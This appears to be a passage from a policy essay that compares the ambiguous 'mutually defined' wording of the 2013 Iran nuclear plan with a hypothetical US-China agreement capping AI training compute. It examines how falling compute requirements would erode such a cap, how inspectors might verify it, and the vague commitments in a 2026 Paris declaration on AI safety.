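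The state that claims a right could tell its public that every participant "would" have a frontier training programme, and that a ban would not be a programme. It could add that the limits are only "practical" and apply equally to its rivals. The state that denies the right could say that the word "right" does not appear in the agreement, and that no programme exists under it until both sides have defined one. It could also argue that a country gets the benefits of AI by renting access to a foreign model, much as Christopher Ford argued that a country can exercise its right to nuclear energy with imported fuel. The first state would answer that a supplier can cut off access to a model, as Iran's fuel suppliers did after 1979.

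The two governments would gain what Iran and the United States gained. The denying state could accept a rival's training programme without conceding that every other country has a right to one, and the claiming state could accept limits without admitting that it needs permission to train models. They could also start reducing the danger before agreeing on a principle, since that agreement might take decades.

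"Mutually defined" would be harder for the denying state to accept than it was for the Americans in 2013. The phrase then described only Iran's programme, so it gave the United States a veto without restricting anything at home. In an AI agreement, it would also give a rival a say over the denying state's own developers. If that state were the United States, it would have a lot to lose. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. An American negotiator might prefer a clause that limited only other countries, but China would have little reason to sign it.

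Governments may also have no need for the device yet. Rouhani needed ambiguous words because he had told parliament that the right to enrich was a red line. No Chinese or American leader seems to have made a comparable promise about training runs. A text with exact limits and a "without prejudice" clause, or with no mention of rights at all, might work as well and leave less to dispute later. The case for ambiguity will become stronger if governments start making such promises.

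### What a fixed cap permits after three years

The annex has a more serious weakness than the clause. Physics fixes the separation work needed to enrich uranium, so a kilogram at 93% will take as much work in 2036 as it does now. Iran could build centrifuges that did the work faster, which is why the 2015 deal specified the type as well as the number. A cap in FLOP doesn't need that precaution, because a faster chip still has to carry out the same operations. But better algorithms and training data keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given capability.

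The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Anson Ho reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

If the cap is C and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap achieves what would have required C × gᵗ at the start. The table applies this formula to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. It is an illustration based on estimates from Ho and the MIRI draft, not a forecast that either made about a treaty.

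| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year, the cap permits the equivalent of | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 times (used in the MIRI draft) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 1.25 × 10³¹ |

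By Ho's best guess, a developer that obeyed the cap for three years could end up with a model that would have taken a thousand times the permitted compute when the parties signed. For comparison, the centrifuges that Iran kept under the 2015 deal would have needed about 13 months to enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb. If the work required to enrich it had fallen tenfold each year, they would have needed about 40 days after one year, four days after two and less than ten hours after three.

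The lower estimates may be out of date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a finding from 231 language models that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The MIRI draft's threefold figure and the safety report's range of two to six times appear to come from the same 2024 study, so they are not independent confirmation. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its figure partly by assigning subjective weights to different levels of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly falls by factors of between 2 and 400, with a median of about 10, using a method its authors considered "quite unreliable".

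A cap might slow the fall. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), most algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. Ho describes an experiment in which switching from an older design to the transformer, which current language models use, made training 6 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains depend on scale in this way, some of the measured improvement came from making runs larger, which a cap would stop. But Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the rest, and notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. The tenfold row may therefore be too pessimistic, but a fixed cap would still become less restrictive over time.

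The cap would also still slow developers down. The safety report estimates that the compute used in the largest runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that growth and the fall in the compute needed both continued, and their effects simply multiplied, developers would achieve a thousandfold gain in a little under two years without a cap and in three years with one, on Ho's best guess. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, the same gain would take about two and a half years without a cap and more than six with one.

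### Keeping the limit from loosening

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap, but on Ho's best guess it would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP in three years to hold capability steady. After two years it would already be below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. The claiming state, having told its public that it had secured a frontier training programme, would then have to explain why it could no longer use as much compute as a model from 2025.

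The parties would also have to agree on how fast to lower the cap. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls twofold a year and the cap drops tenfold, they lose permitted capability every year. If those rates are reversed, permitted capability grows fivefold a year. Each government would have reason to believe the estimate that suited it. The 2013 plan worked partly because nobody in Geneva disputed how to measure enrichment. With AI, the disagreement that the clause was meant to set aside could return as a dispute over the statistics in the annex.

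The rule for changing a threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. After a veto, the old threshold returns, although it now permits more than it did when the parties agreed on it. An AI annex could borrow snapback's design by lowering the threshold by a stated factor every six months unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged.

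The parties could instead restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because, if that requirement fell threefold each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Research restrictions would also be the hardest part of an agreement to write ambiguously. The 2013 plan's loose wording on research led to the quarrel over the IR-5 centrifuge. Inspectors could at least see that centrifuge, whereas an algorithm can be a few lines of code.

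An agreement could also limit capability directly, as inspectors measured enrichment levels. Scher and colleagues would prefer that, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing it afterwards may be too late if it is dangerous.

Existing models raise a further problem that resembles Iran's stockpile, because the work that went into them doesn't have to be repeated. Iran could dilute its uranium, but there is no equivalent way to reverse the training of a model that others have copied. Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the training compute. This is why the invented annex, like the MIRI draft, has a lower limit for further training of existing models.

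### What inspectors could check

For a cap to work, somebody has to count operations. This is easier for very large runs, which need thousands of specialised chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that many treaty proposals rely on training compute for this reason, at least as a first filter. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips.

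The size of hidden cluster that matters depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year. They would need about 400 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so inspectors could safely ignore them when the agreement began. But if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, after three years the same chips could match that capability with a run of about five months. If it fell threefold a year, they would still need about 15 years. A faster fall therefore weakens the cap and obliges inspectors to look for smaller sites.

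Other gaps exist from the start, because governments might refuse to open military data centres and developers might split a run among many small clusters. Barnett also points out that inspectors have to distinguish training from ordinary use of a finished model, and that models can become more capable by computing for longer when they answer. A cap on training does not cover this extra computation. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include computation after the initial training, so an annex would have to define what counts.

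Defenders of the device could reply that the 2013 plan did not guarantee that Iran had no secret sites either. It relied on inspecting the declared plants and the workshops and mines that would supply a hidden one. An AI agreement could start with the largest data centres and the chip factories. However, AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, which already had trained inspectors and a safeguards agreement with Iran. The MIRI draft would also have inspectors review a developer's training code and data. An American company would object strongly to showing these to Chinese officials, even if the clause tactfully called it a transparency measure.

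### Companies and other countries

Iran's government owned its enrichment programme and could order centrifuges to be idled. Private companies train most of the leading American AI models. The word "programme" fits badly because the United States has several competing developers and no national programme to define. A non-binding plan like that of 2013 would not oblige any of these developers to comply.

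The MIRI draft requires each state not to permit prohibited runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", as is usual for treaties. Governments could do the same under a political commitment if they passed their own laws, and Amodei's proposed power to block risky training would be one way to enforce a cap. Those laws should leave out the ambiguous clause, because a company's lawyers would have a strong incentive to argue that a run was not "frontier" training and would find it much harder to dispute a cap of 10²⁶.

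The number of parties is less of an obstacle than it seems, because two countries account for more than four-fifths of the computing capacity delivered since 2022, by the Epoch Brief's figures. Two governments can negotiate an ambiguous phrase more easily than 190 can, since each new signatory may interpret it differently. The MIRI draft also begins with an executive council of only the United States and China.

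The agreement could not stay limited to the United States and China for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Other governments would then have to accept limits they had not negotiated, and many of them sponsored the resolution on equal opportunities. They could complain, as developing countries do about export controls under the NPT, that the countries that got there first wrote the rules. A clause saying that the agreement sets no precedent would protect their legal position, but they would probably also want access to chips or models.

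### Speed and damage that cannot be undone

The Geneva agreement came eight months after Burns took a new American position to Oman, and the parties needed another 20 months to reach the 2015 deal. On Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of about 5 in the first period and nearly 50 in the second. Iran and the six powers could extend their interim limits because 5% enrichment meant the same in 2015 as in 2013. A fixed cap on AI compute would be weaker each time it was extended, because developers could do more with the same amount of compute.

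Speed is also a reason to use the device. If negotiators insisted on settling the principle first, the cap they wanted might become useless before they agreed. Even on the tenfold estimate, a cap in a six-month interim agreement would weaken by only a factor of about three. But negotiators would have to replace or tighten the agreement on time, and the parties to the 2013 plan missed their deadline more than once.

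The Iranian agreements left time to correct mistakes. Iran could send surplus heavy water abroad, and the 2015 limits were meant to keep it at least a year from enough uranium for a bomb, so governments could argue about a clause for weeks without much danger. A developer that trains a model above the cap can't undo the violation so easily. Barnett considers developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, partly because a state could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Such a model may take tens of thousands of chips to train, but a copy may need only a few to run.

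One answer is to stop a disputed run while the parties argue, as the invented annex provides. Under a similar rule in the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and may resume only with the technical body's approval. But the argument may not end. If the run resumes after 30 days, a government can obtain a dangerous model by prolonging the argument, while keeping the run paused until both sides agree lets a government cripple a rival's developers by objecting to everything. The drafters can't avoid choosing between these rules by using ambiguous wording.

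How far this counts against the device depends on what the cap is for. If governments mainly want to slow a race and reduce mistrust, an agreement that loosens gradually and needs renegotiating every six months may still be worth having. If they think one dangerous model could lead to extinction, as Scher and colleagues do, they can't accept a rule that works only most of the time. They might still leave open whether states train smaller models by right or by permission, but the ban and its enforcement procedure would have to be clear.

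### "Where appropriate" in the Paris Call

The declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026 has the opposite balance from the 2013 plan, with flexible wording and no exact annex. The Élysée, which hosted the signing, titled it *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Lists of the other signatories differ. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine states and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six states and ten companies.

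In the Dutch ministry's text, developers commit to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could sign this without changing anything if it already lets outsiders test its models, or if it considers outside testing inappropriate for its current models.

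The phrase "mutually defined" in the 2013 plan supported two opposed readings, and each government defended its own in public, although the plan specified how many cascades Iran had to leave idle at Fordow. "Where appropriate" in the declaration is ordinary vagueness, because each signatory can decide what it has promised and an inspector could hardly ever report a breach. Some of the other promises are firmer, such as the developers' commitment to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. But Stanciuc reported that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thought it was too weak.

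The declaration's signatories could fairly answer that they were starting a process. They committed to a common framework for evaluating models, supported by technical standards, and those standards could become the missing annex. The standards might require an outside evaluator from an agreed list to test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP before its developer releases it or uses it internally. The words "where appropriate" could then stay in the declaration and cover only smaller models. The threshold would have to be lowered regularly, as a training cap would, and the testing requirement would not bind developers in the United States or China until their governments joined or the companies signed for themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in Paris.
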